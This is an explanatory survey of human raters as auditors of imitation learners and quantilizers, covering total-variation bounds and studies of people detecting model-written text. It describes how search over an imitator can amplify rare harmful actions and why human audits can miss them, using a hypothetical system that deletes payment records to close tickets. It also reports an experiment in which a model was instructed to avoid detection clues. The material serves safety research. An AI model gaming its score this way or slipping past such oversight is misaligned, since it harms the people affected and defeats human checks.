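# Human judges as detectors of implausible actions in imitated behavior

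## Imitators, quantilizers and the question put to the judge

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by copying recorded behavior, usually that of people. Designers supply records of situations and what somebody did in each, and the program learns to predict the action from the situation, so the designers do not have to specify what the people were trying to achieve. The approach interests AI safety researchers because a machine that acts as people do should mostly cause the kinds of trouble that people cause. This reasoning is less secure when a second program searches the imitated actions for those that score well on some goal, because the search may find actions that the imitation got wrong and that hardly any person would take.

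One proposed safeguard is to show human raters the actions a machine is considering and ask whether a person would plausibly take them. Nobody appears to have tested this safeguard as a whole. Whether it would work depends on how much a search can magnify an imitation's errors and on exactly what the raters have to decide.

### How an imitator comes by its probabilities

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) calls whoever supplies the behavior the demonstrator and the program that copies it the imitator. The demonstrator may be one person or a whole population. People are not consistent. A clerk may respond to a complaint with a refund on Monday and to the same complaint with a request for a receipt on Tuesday. A good imitator therefore assigns a probability to every action available in each situation, and this should match the probability that the demonstrator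 would take that action.

The simplest training method, behavioral cloning, treats the situation as the input and the recorded action as the label to predict. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, trained a small neural network this way on 901 hand-played runs of Mountain Car, a simple driving task. Training adjusts the network to give the recorded actions high probability. The usual penalty for each record is −log M(a), where M(a) is the probability the imitator gave to the action a that the person took.

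An imitator of this kind gives some probability to actions that nobody demonstrated. Its last layer typically turns a raw score for each action into a probability by exponentiating the score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, and an exponential is never zero. The penalty also discourages zero probabilities, since it becomes infinite if the imitator gives zero to an action that then turns up. This is reasonable for a predictor. An action that people take once in a million decisions will probably be missing from a hundred thousand records, and an imitator that ruled out everything it had not seen would wrongly treat that action as impossible.

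The records, however, give very little guidance on how much probability a particular unseen action should get. If an otherwise perfect imitator moves a small share ε of its probability to an action that people never take, its average penalty rises by −log(1 − ε), which is roughly ε. For a share of one in a million, the rise is about a millionth, far too small to notice in the ordinary noise of training. But if people take an action with probability p and the imitator gives it only p/k, the average penalty from those occasions rises by p log k, which grows without limit as the imitator's probability approaches zero. Training of this sort therefore penalizes an imitator less for giving a little probability to unreal actions than for excluding real ones.

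### The quantilizer and its guarantee

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, a 2016 paper for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's workshop *AI, Ethics, and Society*. She started from the problem that designers rarely manage to write down everything they care about. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. A system that always takes the highest-scoring action will exploit errors in the written goal that make bad actions score well.

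A quantilizer takes a score for each action and a base distribution, which assigns each action a probability. It keeps the best-scoring fraction q of the base distribution, measured by probability rather than by number of actions, and draws at random from what it has kept. Suppose four actions, in ascending order of score, have base probabilities of 60, 30, 8 and 2 percent. With q at 0.1, the quantilizer keeps the last two, which together make up 10 percent, and chooses them 80 and 20 percent of the time. Each is now ten times as likely as before. With q at 0.05, it keeps the best action's full 2 percentage points and only 3 of the third action's 8, so it chooses the best action 40 percent of the time and the third 60 percent.

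At q = 1 the quantilizer reproduces the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer over the actions that the base distribution allows. When actions tie at the cutoff, Taylor and Carey order them arbitrarily, while *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to their base probabilities. The guarantee holds under both conventions.

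That guarantee begins with a cap. Write B(a) for the base probability of an action and Q(a) for the probability with which the quantilizer chooses it. Then

Q(a) ≤ B(a)/q

for every action, because the quantilizer only discards low-scoring actions and scales up the rest by 1/q. Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. The designer need not know what it is. The quantilizer's expected cost is the sum of Q(a)c(a) over all actions, and replacing each Q(a) by the larger B(a)/q gives

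expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution.

A quantilizer that draws from the top tenth does at most ten times as much harm, on average, as drawing from the base distribution. For the top hundredth, the limit is a hundred times. MIRI reports that Taylor also proved that quantilization is optimal among strategies that limit average harm in this way.

The bound depends on costs never being negative. If the designer left out benefits as well as harms, the average hidden cost of the base distribution may be small only because large benefits from some actions offset large harms from others, and the selection may keep the harms and drop the benefits. Carey showed that if the hidden benefit of an action can never exceed some amount b, the bound worsens by b(1 − q)/q, and that without such a limit there is no bound.

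Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason may be that the cap applies to each decision separately, so a system that quantilizes ten decisions one at a time can multiply the probability of a particular sequence of ten choices by up to (1/q)^10.

*Quantilization*, a glossary entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes the design as more of a theoretical tool than something an engineer could build, but an approximation is easy to build. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post that expands on Taylor's paper, recommends sampling from a suitably conditioned generative model, a program that produces new text or actions resembling its training data. One can draw n proposals from the model and keep the one with the highest score. An action can be chosen only if at least one of the n draws produced it, so its chance of being chosen is at most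 n times its base probability, which is the quantilizer's cap with n in place of 1/q.

### When the base distribution is itself an imitation

MIRI's announcement gives, as an example of a base distribution, a set of actions weighted by how likely a human is to perform them. Nobody has such a list for any task of interest. A designer has an imitator instead, and when the imitator supplies the base distribution, the cap becomes Q(a) ≤ M(a)/q. The theorem is still true, but it now compares the quantilizer with the imitator, and the cost of what people do no longer appears in the inequality.

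To bring people back in, write D(a) for the probability with which the demonstrator takes the action. For any action that people sometimes take,

Q(a) ≤ (1/q) × (M(a)/D(a)) × D(a).

The quantilizer can therefore make an action up to (1/q) × M(a)/D(a) times as common as it is among people, where the ratio M(a)/D(a) is the imitator's own error. If the imitator is accurate, the ratio is one and Taylor's bound applies relative to human behavior. If the imitator sometimes takes an action that people never take, there is no finite bound. In one of MIRI's illustrations, a quantilizer tasked with reducing cancer rates will tend to avoid doing so by spreading some other terminal illness, provided that this strategy is improbable under the base distribution. An imitator that gives the strategy slightly too much probability weakens this protection, and the strategy will score well if it does reduce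 cancer rates.

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) lists "robust human imitation" and "mild optimization" as separate research problems. Quantilization is a form of mild optimization, but a quantilizer that uses an imitator as its base depends on progress in both.

Carey made the related point that his agents had only samples from the demonstrators' distribution and only approximated the quantilizer that the theorems describe. He tested them on three games in which the written score differed from the true one. The quantilizers beat a plain optimizer on the true score in all three. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizer with q at 0.01 did substantially better in a hopping robot game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two. One of those was a pinball game, the only one of the three with a theoretical guarantee. Carey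 measured average scores over a few runs, which provide little evidence about how often an agent takes an action that people almost never take.

The imitator can overestimate or underestimate the probability of an action, making M(a)/D(a) greater or less than one, and the two errors have different consequences. If an overestimated action also scores well, the quantilizer multiplies the excess probability by up to 1/q, and any harm from the action grows with it. An underestimated action is taken less than 1/q times as often as people take it. This mainly makes the quantilizer less useful, since a clever solution that a few people would have found may never appear. Underestimation can still cause harm, because probabilities add up to one and the imitator must give the missing probability to other actions. It does little damage if that probability is spread over ordinary actions.

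Cohen and colleagues designed an imitator around this asymmetry. It keeps a set of candidate models of the demonstrator that fit the record well, and it gives each action the lowest probability that any candidate gives it. Where the candidates' probabilities differ, the minimums add up to less than one, and with the leftover probability the imitator hands the decision back to the demonstrator. They proved that if an event would be unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, its probability with the imitator in charge is bounded. In a toy example, an imitator of a travel agent chose restaurant features for three fussy clients, who would quit if the pattern of recommendations strayed too clearly from their taste. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator consulted the agent about 487 times per run and no client quit. The proof requires that the true demonstrator be among the candidates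 from the start, and that the designer have some idea of its initial weight. An ordinary neural network trained by behavioral cloning has no such set of candidates, so a designer needs another way to find actions whose probability the network overestimates.

In a hypothetical case, a company trains an imitator on the work of its office clerks, who answer tickets about disputed payments. A quantilizer draws from the imitator's proposals with q at 1 in 1,000, and its score rewards closing tickets. Deleting the payment records would close a ticket because nothing would remain to dispute. The imitator gives this action a probability of 1 in 10,000, while real clerks would do it once in 100 million tickets. Whether raters could notice the difference depends on how accurate their detection is at such small probabilities.

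### What the judge has to decide

Researchers have asked human judges of machine behavior two questions. One is whether a person or a machine produced an item (the source question). The other is whether a person would plausibly act this way in the given situation (the plausibility question).

The source question compares two producers, a human and a machine. A judge who knew both distributions exactly and saw human and machine items equally often would do best to answer "machine" whenever M(a) is larger than D(a), that is, whenever the action is overestimated. In principle, then, the judge's answers would tell a safety auditor exactly what they want to know. But real judges do not know M(a), and they look for signs of a machine, such as an unusual turn of phrase or a reply that came too fast. Those signs can identify the producer even when the action is harmless.

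The judge can answer the plausibility question without knowing anything about the machine. The judge compares the action with an idea of what people do, and the answer is good to the extent that this idea agrees with D(a). The answer alone doesn't show whether the imitator made a mistake. An imitator that gave the deletion of payment records a probability of 1 in 100 million would be exactly right about the clerks, and a sensible judge would still call the action implausible. The auditor has to compare the judge's answer with the imitator's probability, and a bare "implausible" is a coarse measurement for this because it doesn't distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100 million.

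Raters can also interpret the wording differently. A rater may consider whether a typical clerk would delete the records, or whether any clerk might, perhaps an angry one on the last day of the job. Someone who can imagine the angry clerk may well answer yes, although the auditor was asking how often clerks would do it.

For either question, one can sort a judge's answers into four groups. "Faulty" stands here for whatever the judge is supposed to flag.

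| | Judge flags the item | Judge passes the item | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item is faulty | Hit | Miss | Hit rate: hits divided by all faulty items |
| Item is sound | False alarm | Correct pass | False-alarm rate: false alarms divided by all sound items |
| All items | All flags | All passes | Bias: the judge's readiness to flag, whatever the item |

The same flag can be right under one question and wrong under the other. If the imitator proposes an ordinary refund and the judge flags it, the flag is a hit under the source question, because a machine produced the refund, but a false alarm under the plausibility question. If a real clerk once deleted the payment records, flagging that deletion is a false alarm under the source question and a hit under the plausibility question. A hit rate from a source experiment therefore can't be applied directly to a plausibility audit.

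Bias needs separate attention because judges with different biases can have the same accuracy. Suppose two judges each review 100 faulty and 100 sound items. The first flags 60 of the faulty items and 20 of the sound ones, and the second flags 90 and 50. Both are right about 140 of the 200 items, but the second misses only 10 faulty items, compared with 40 for the first, and raises 30 more false alarms. An auditor's instructions can shift a judge from one pattern towards the other. For example, raters told that a missed deletion does far more harm than a wasted minute will tend to flag more of everything, which raises their hit rate without making them better at telling faulty items from sound ones.

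## What near-chance detection implies about rare actions

Readers often do no better than chance at telling machine-written text from human writing. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 judgments of news texts, some by human writers and some by six language models (programs trained to predict text), and their scores for the two kinds did not reliably differ. Being this hard to detect does not make a model a safe base for a quantilizer. Two sources can give substantially different probabilities even when people cannot tell them apart, and probabilities that are nearly equal can diverge after the quantilizer has selected among them.

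### The best accuracy any judge can reach

Consider again the ideal judge who knows D(a) and M(a) exactly, sees the demonstrator's and the imitator's actions equally often, and names the more probable source of each. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, works out how often such a judge is wrong. A mistake happens only when the less likely source produced the action, so the error rate is

½ × the sum over all actions of min(D(a), M(a)).

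The sum measures how much the two distributions overlap. It equals one minus the total variation distance (TV), which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of actions. The set with the largest difference is the set S of all overestimated actions, because adding any other action to S, or leaving one out, cannot increase the difference. So TV = M(S) − D(S). Inside S the smaller probability is always the demonstrator's, and outside S it is the imitator's, or the two are equal. The overlap is therefore D(S) + 1 − M(S), which is 1 − TV. The error rate is ½(1 − TV), and

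best possible accuracy = ½ + TV/2.

Suppose clerks answer a certain complaint with a refund 60 percent of the time, a request for a receipt 30 percent and a referral to a manager 10 percent, while the imitator's figures are 50, 30 and 20 percent. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.1, so the best possible judge is right 55 percent of the time.

Real judges do not know these probabilities, but the limit applies to them too. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) starts from Le Cam's lemma, which implies that no detector's hit rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by more than TV. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) gives the same limit for graded scores. If a judge rates every item between 0 and 1, the average ratings of the two sources differ by at most TV.

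A judge's hit rate minus their false alarm rate gives a lower bound on the total variation distance (TV). For example, 80 percent hits and 10 percent false alarms show that TV is at least 0.7. If both rates are 50 percent, the bound is zero, which is true of any two distributions.

The identity assumes two fixed distributions. Schnell objects that human writing has no single distribution, since a schoolchild in an exam and a novelist revising a draft write differently. This is less of a problem for an imitator trained on a particular population, such as one company's clerks, but the judges then need to know how those clerks behave.

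### When the judge is the weak part

Near-chance accuracy may mean that the sources are close, or that the judges are missing differences a better detector would find. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, ran people and programs on the same articles. They collected 30 human-written articles and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, write 30 counterparts with the same titles and subtitles. Four readers who rarely or never used such models for writing flagged 56.7 percent of the machine's articles and about 52 percent of the human ones. Going by these readers alone, TV could be as low as 0.05. Three automatic detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Fast-DetectGPT, flagged all 30 machine articles and none of the human ones. The sample is small: a detector with a true error rate of 10 percent would still get through 30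 articles without a mistake about 4 percent of the time. Even at that rate, TV would be at least 0.8. (Readers who often wrote with language models also did far better than the novices.)

Other detectors do similarly well. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) reports accuracies mostly above 99 percent for detectors tested on the kind of text they were trained on, with a few as low as about 78 percent. An accuracy of 99 percent implies a TV of at least 0.98. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), the language model Claude Fable 5.2 classified 1,000 American news articles and op-eds from November 2026. It flagged 95.2 percent of the articles Pangram labels as machine-written and 1.8 percent of those Pangram labels as human. This is weaker evidence because it measures agreement between two detectors,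 which could both be wrong about the same article.

One reason for the gap is that people and programs rely on different evidence. *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito and Callison-Burch, 2019) compared several ways of drawing text from a language model. One of them, top-k sampling, picks each word from the k most probable words under the model. This avoids odd word choices that would alert a reader, but it also leaves out rare words that human writers use, which a program can detect by counting words. Ippolito and Callison-Burch concluded that improvements in sampling had mainly fooled people, while introducing statistical oddities that made automatic detection easy.

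Results from articles may overstate the gap for actions, since a long text contains many small choices whose slight differences add up. Chakraborty and colleagues show that as a detector receives more independent items from the same source, the total variation distance (TV) between the two possible batches approaches one exponentially fast. A clerk's single choice between giving a refund and asking for a receipt provides much less evidence, and TV may in fact be small there. But the human judge would score about 50 percent whether or not TV was small. A near-chance score from a strong automatic detector would be more informative, though a better detector might still exist.

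### Small differences and large ratios

Suppose the auditor has somehow established that TV is small. In the hypothetical office that answers tickets about disputed payments, the imitator deletes the payment records once in 10,000 tickets, and real clerks do so once in 100 million. If this is the only action the imitator takes more often than clerks do, TV is 0.00009999, or about 0.0001. The best possible detector is then right 50.005 percent of the time, or five more times in 100,000 than a coin toss.

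The quantilizer's score rewards closing tickets, and q is 1 in 1,000. If deletion scores in the top thousandth of the imitator's proposals, the quantilizer is 1,000 times as likely to choose it as the imitator is to propose it. The table compares this with a quantilizer that draws from real clerks' actions.

| | Base: real clerks | Base: the imitator |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of deletion per ticket, before selection | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 |
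| Chance of deletion per ticket, after selection | 0.001% | 10% |
| Expected deletions at 1,000 tickets a day | 1 in 100 days | 100 a day |

The result is much the same if the company draws 1,000 proposals from the imitator and takes the best. At least one of the 1,000 will be a deletion 9.5 percent of the time. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* gives a general warning that selecting less and less likely outputs makes it more likely that one of them is something no human would have produced.

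An accuracy of 50.005 percent is also compatible with a harmless error. The imitator might instead give refunds 60.01 percent of the time where clerks give them 60 percent, and ask for a receipt 29.99 percent of the time instead of 30. TV is again 0.0001, but the ratio M(a)/D(a) never rises above 1.0002, so a quantilizer drawing from this imitator is held to almost exactly the same cap as with real clerks. The quantilizer's guarantee relative to human behavior depends on these ratios, and a small TV does not limit them because TV adds up differences between probabilities. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) constructs an extreme case in which the machine puts a share of its probability equal to TV on texts that people never write, which makes the ratio for those texts infinite however small TV is.

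In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) expect errors like the clerk imitator's in unfamiliar situations, where an imitator does not know enough to rule actions out. They also reject using total variation to limit an optimizer, even when the imitation is perfect. They find that KL divergence, which is more sensitive, can fail when the base is a learned imitator.

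A small TV still limits the expected harm when the possible harm has a ceiling. If no action can cost more than $10,000, a TV of 0.0001 means that the imitator costs at most $1 more per ticket, on average, than the clerks. Quantilizing with q at 1 in 1,000 can raise that extra cost to $1,000. Without a ceiling, no value of TV above zero limits the expected cost. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2022 that unlikely events stay unlikely under their cautious imitator. Their theorem does not require a ceiling, and they contrast it with earlier work on imitation that does.

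### How close the imitation would have to be

One can still ask how small TV must be to make the quantilizer safe whatever form the error takes. Let E be any event, meaning any set of actions. The imitator gives E at most TV more probability than the demonstrator does, and the quantilizer multiplies the imitator's probability by at most 1/q, so

Q(E) ≤ M(E)/q ≤ D(E)/q + TV/q.

The first term on the right is the cap that would apply with real people as the base, and TV/q is the most the imitator's errors can add.

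The same limit holds for the probabilities themselves. Suppose one quantilizer draws from the imitator and another from real people, and each works down the ranking from the best action until it has kept a total probability of q. The one that stops lower in the ranking keeps at least as large a fraction of every action as the other does. On any set of actions, the one that stops higher can therefore keep more than the other by at most TV, the largest difference between their base distributions on any set. Both keep the same total, so the reverse excess is also at most TV. Dividing by q converts the kept amounts to probabilities and gives a limit of TV/q. The clerk example reaches this limit, since 0.0001 divided by 0.001 is 0.1.

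Suppose the company wants the imitator's errors to add no more than 1 in 1,000 to the probability of any event. With q at 1 in 1,000, TV must be at most one in a million, and the best possible detector must score no more than 50.00005 percent. To tell that score from exactly 50 percent, an experimenter needs a margin of error no wider than the difference. The usual 95 percent margin for a score near one half is 0.98 divided by the square root of the number of judgments, which leads to these requirements:

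| q | Largest TV allowed | Best possible accuracy | Judgments needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 50.005% | About 400 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 50.0005% | About 40 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 50.00005% | About 4 trillion |

A study of 1,000 judgments has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. If its judges score exactly 50 percent, their true accuracy could still be 53 percent, which gives a TV of 0.06. That is 60,000 times the amount allowed in the last row. Dividing 0.06 by q gives an upper bound of 60, and since a probability cannot exceed one, the study sets no limit on what the quantilizer might do.

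The 2,318 judgments in *Can Humans Tell?* would have a margin of error of about 2 percentage points if each were an independent yes-or-no answer. Participants in that study became less accurate after about 30 items and increasingly answered "fake". At 30 judgments per person, 4 trillion judgments would take about 130 billion people. Even then, the results would show that the total variation distance is small only if the judges were ideal detectors, since ordinary readers can score 50 percent on sources that an ideal detector could easily tell apart.

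### Random samples and chosen actions

These calculations concern average accuracy on randomly drawn items, and a defender of human audits can fairly reply that an audit need not work that way. Suppose two judges evaluate the clerk imitator. The first passes everything, including deletions, and scores exactly 50 percent. The second flags every deletion, passes everything else, and scores 50.005 percent, the highest score possible. The company needs the second judge, but an experiment would rarely distinguish the two. A sample of 1,000 items, half of them from the imitator, has only about a 5 percent chance of containing even one deletion. In the other 95 percent of such experiments, the two judges give identical answers.

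Near-chance accuracy is therefore weak evidence for or against the audit, and so is high accuracy. A judge might reach 90 percent by noticing phrases the machine overuses, without ever having to judge whether a deletion was plausible.

A single item can be very informative even when the average item is not. Schnell points out that a large likelihood ratio (how many times more probable an observation is under one source than under the other) can be powerful evidence. A deletion is 10,000 times more probable from the imitator than from the clerks, so if both sources supply equal numbers of items, a judge who sees one can be 99.99 percent sure that the imitator produced it. Concentrated errors also take fewer samples to find. An ideal judge examining a batch from one source could need only tens of thousands of samples, because one deletion would make the judge nearly certain of the source. Chakraborty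 and colleagues estimate that detection takes about 1/TV² samples, which would be 100 million here, but that rate is right for a slight difference spread over common actions.

Sometimes a detector needs to judge only plausibility. In a case constructed in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, no detector can do better than one that ranks texts only by how improbable they are for a human writer.

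An auditor can also choose what to show. Schnell contrasts a program that receives a finished essay with the interrogator in Alan Turing's imitation game, who questions an unseen respondent and chooses each question based on earlier answers. The accuracy identity still holds for any fixed way of questioning, but well-chosen questions can increase TV. Suppose the clerk has access to the database on one ticket in a hundred, and the imitator deletes records on 1 in 100 of those tickets and never on the others. The figure of 1 in 10,000 is then its average over all tickets. An auditor who tests only the tickets with database access gets a TV of about 0.01 instead of 0.0001. Examining the quantilizer's own choices helps even more, since one in ten of them may be a deletion.

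A judge could therefore catch the right actions if they have an accurate sense of how often people do rare things. Deletion is an easy case because it sounds outrageous. But real clerks also do many odd things, and an accurate imitator will do them at the same rate. Suppose clerks and the imitator both send a voucher for some peculiar sum once in 10,000 tickets. A judge who flags whatever looks odd will flag both the voucher and the deletion, and the auditor will learn little about which one the imitator does too often. To separate them, the judge must recognize that deletion is 10,000 times rarer than the voucher among real clerks. A clerk who handles 50 tickets a day would send such a voucher about once in 200 working days, and would almost certainly retire without having seen or made a deletion.

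## Experiments on telling model-written from human-written text

Most experiments with human judges of machine behavior have used text, and in nearly all of those the judges had to say whether a person or a machine wrote it. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) covers 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell machine-made text, images or voices from human ones. In 17 studies, the researchers were not confident that people could do better than chance. In six they concluded that people could, and in seven they took no clear position. Thirteen of the 17 and three of the six tested text.

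The accuracies run from 28 to 100 percent, but neither extreme means much. The 100 percent comes from two expert poets who both identified the machine's poem, which would happen one time in four by guessing. The 28 percent is the rate at which 20 language instructors recognized machine translations. No false-alarm rate is given, so this hit rate may reflect only a reluctance to answer "machine".

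The studies differed so much in design that Ramos did not combine them into an average effect. Ramos calculated a margin of error for each result, using the number of raters as the sample size, and only two of the 24 results on text were clearly above 50 percent. Those two do not include a study in which two raters of personal statements for a physical therapy program were right 97 and 99 percent of the time, because with a sample size of two, the margin for even perfect accuracy reaches down to 34 percent. Counting raters this way is reasonable for estimating how well people in general do, since two raters are too few to represent them, but it is a poor way to find out whether some people can do the task very well, which a company hiring auditors would want to know.

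### Ordinary readers

Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, ran one of the larger recent experiments. They showed 214 people texts from a collection of 500 in ten genres, half written by humans and half by language models. After screening for quality, they analyzed 7,943 judgments. About 59 percent were correct, and the readers leaned slightly towards answering "human". With so many judgments, the 9 points above chance are unlikely to be luck. Two automatic detectors scored 88 percent on the same material, so the texts contained differences that the readers missed or misread.

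*Can Humans Tell?* reports a more discouraging result, but the evidence is weaker than one would expect from a study with 1,054 participants. They rated news texts on a scale from "certainly machine" to "certainly human", and the average ratings of machine and human texts differed by 0.04 standard deviations. About 98 percent of the texts were machine-written, so if the 2,318 judgments followed the same split, only about 46 concerned human writing. With so few, the study would miss a true difference of 0.3 standard deviations, which is enough for about 56 percent accuracy, in roughly half of attempts. The reported counts are also inconsistent, since each participant reportedly judged at least five texts, which would make at least 5,270 judgments.

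In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers judged whether research summaries were human-written, machine-written, or human-written with a machine's edits. They were right no more often than the one time in three expected from guessing. They often suspected that a model had helped, but only about 10 percent of their answers were "machine-written".

A judge in a live conversation can ask questions. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California San Diego, ran Turing's imitation game, in which a judge questions both a person and a machine. When they instructed GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, to adopt a persona, judges took it for the human 73 percent of the time. In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Jones attributes this result to the prompts, which led the models to show human directness, humor and fallibility.

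A rate of 73 percent is far from the 50 percent expected if the person and the model were indistinguishable. The opposite verdicts would have been right 73 percent of the time, so the questioners must have noticed real differences and drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) had already found that people could barely tell model-written profiles from human-written ones, using much weaker models. They collected self-descriptions from Airbnb, the dating site OkCupid and the freelance marketplace Guru, then trained versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI models, to write new ones. These models were imitators in the strict sense because each was trained to match the writing of one population. In the three main experiments, participants named the source correctly 50 to 52 percent of the time. Offering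 half of the participants in the dating experiment a bonus for accuracy made no difference.

The participants agreed with one another slightly more often than they would have by guessing independently. Since they were rarely right more than half the time, they must have shared mistaken ideas about how machines write.

### Readers who do much better

Russell and colleagues tested five people who often used language models for writing tasks such as editing and copywriting, alongside the four novices who had scored near chance. On the same 60 articles, the five flagged 92.7 percent of the machine-written articles and 3.3 percent of the human-written ones as machine-written. The paper's summary table gives their false-alarm rate as 4.0 percent, but their individual rates average 3.3, so the lower figure is probably right. The difference is one judgment in 150. The novices' false-alarm rate also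 differs by one judgment, from 52.5 percent in the text to 51.7 in the table.

The five readers then judged four more sets of 60 articles. The machine-written half of the first set came from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that of the second from GPT-4o with an extra round of paraphrasing, and that of the last two from o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model that works through a problem at length before answering. For the final set, the researchers paid the readers to write down the clues they looked for, then instructed o1-pro to avoid them. The table gives each reader's hit rate and, in brackets, false-alarm rate, both in percent.

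| Machine's articles | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 | Reader 4 | Reader 5 | Majority of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.7 (3.3) | 96.7 (0) | 86.7 (6.7) | 90.0 (6.7) | 93.3 (0) | 100 (0) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 (0) | 80.0 (30.0) | 100 (0) | 96.7 (13.3) | 93.3 (6.7) | 100 (0) |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 100 (0) | 86.7 (10.0) | 93.3 (0) | 100 (10.0) | 93.3 (0) | 100 (0) |
| o1-pro | 96.7 (6.7) | 90.0 (10.0) | 16.7 (0) | 100 (0) | 93.3 (0) | 96.7 (0) |
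| o1-pro, avoiding clues | 90.0 (23.3) | 86.7 (10.0) | 0 (3.3) | 100 (0) | 93.3 (0) | 100 (0) |

The group's majority vote was wrong on one of 300 articles. Some automatic detectors were much less reliable. GPTZero flagged all the plain GPT-4o articles but only 46.7 percent of those in the last set. The vote was accurate partly because the readers had different habits, so a mistake by one or two of them did not change the result.

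Five people is a small sample, and the researchers did not choose them at random. They first tried five readers of varied backgrounds, found that one was almost perfect, and recruited four more with a similar background. All four did well, which suggests that background matters, but the experiment cannot show how common this ability is. The task also encouraged care, because readers earned $2 per article and had to write a paragraph explaining each decision.

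Wang, Xing and colleagues also looked for the upper limit of human ability in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025, published by the Association for Computational Linguistics in 2026). Their 19 annotators, who all researched or worked with language models, judged texts in their native languages. They averaged 87.6 percent accuracy on about 8,800 examples from 16 datasets in nine languages. Many of the individual results come from a single annotator, and the average gives a test of 100 examples the same weight as a test of 1,000.

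In most of these tests the annotators saw two texts side by side and knew that exactly one was human. This is easier than judging a text alone, because a human text that seems rather mechanical can still seem more human than the one next to it. On the usual statistical model of such judgments, a reader who gets 80 percent of single texts right would get about 88 percent of pairs right. Wang and colleagues used single texts for only two datasets, and accuracy was 80.0 percent for Russian academic summaries and 50.1 percent for tweets in Arabic dialects. The paired format does not fully explain the annotators' accuracy. With Chinese student essays they had to allow for pairs in which both texts were human or both were machine-made, and they were still right 97 percent of the time.

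Outside the laboratory, detection may be easier because people who pass off a model's writing as their own often don't try to hide it. For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), two raters read online survey participants' answers and suspected that 17.9 percent of them came from a language model. Automatic checks flagged 80 percent of the participants the raters suspected, plus 11 the raters had passed. The researchers attributed the raters' success mostly to participants not trying to evade detection.

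### Experience and feedback

The readers with the best results all knew language models well, but frequent use does not seem to be enough. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) tested 254 native Czech speakers. GPT-4o wrote continuations of Czech texts from their first 500 words. For each of 17 pairs, participants saw about 100 words of GPT-4o's continuation beside about 100 words of the real one and said which was human. How often participants used AI made no significant difference to their accuracy.

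This does not necessarily contradict Russell and colleagues, because the two studies measured different kinds of experience with AI. Russell's expert readers worked on machine-written prose and had reason to notice how it was put together, whereas the Czech participants reported only how often they used AI. A person can consult a chatbot every day for facts or computer code without paying attention to its style. Russell's novices included people who used language models, but never for writing. The Czech passages were also much shorter than Russell's articles, which ran up to 1,000 words, so even a reader who knew GPT-4o's style would have had less text to judge.

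Feedback had a clearer effect. Milička and colleagues told a randomly chosen group of participants the right answer after each pair. This group was right 65.1 percent of the time, compared with 55.4 percent for the others. Their odds of a correct answer rose by about 5 percent with each further pair, while the group without feedback showed no significant change. Some participants without feedback were repeatedly wrong, presumably because nothing prompted them to abandon a bad rule.

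Jakesch and colleagues, however, gave half of the participants in their professional-profile experiment the same kind of feedback, and it had no effect. Those participants scored 51.2 percent. They judged 12 profiles, one at a time, which gave them few chances to spot a pattern. The model-written profiles may also have contained fewer patterns to learn. Jakesch and colleagues trained their models on tens of thousands of real profiles and generated text with some randomness in the choice of words. Milička and colleagues set GPT-4o to take the most probable word at every step, which tends to make a model's text repetitive. In their printed example, a mushroom expert begins one sentence after another with "I love".

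Other attempts at training also had mixed results. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021) tested three short lessons on untrained readers. According to Milička and colleagues, only the lesson with labeled examples produced a significant improvement. In *Real or Fake Text?* (2022), players read a passage sentence by sentence and guessed where a machine had taken over from a human writer. They improved over time and differed widely in skill, and the researchers concluded that detection can be taught. Kalashnikova and colleagues found a learning effect of 0.1 to 0.2 percent, too small to matter in practice.

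### Length, genre and warning

A longer text contains more evidence, which fits the near-chance result for Arabic tweets, but the extra length helps only readers who know what to look for. Russell's novices read whole articles and still did about as well as chance. Jakesch and colleagues used longer profiles in two of their three main experiments, partly to test whether short profiles had limited accuracy, and accuracy stayed near 50 percent. Shorter texts are also not always harder to judge. In an earlier experiment listed by Wang and colleagues, 203 people scored 78 percent on social media comments and only 57 percent on news.

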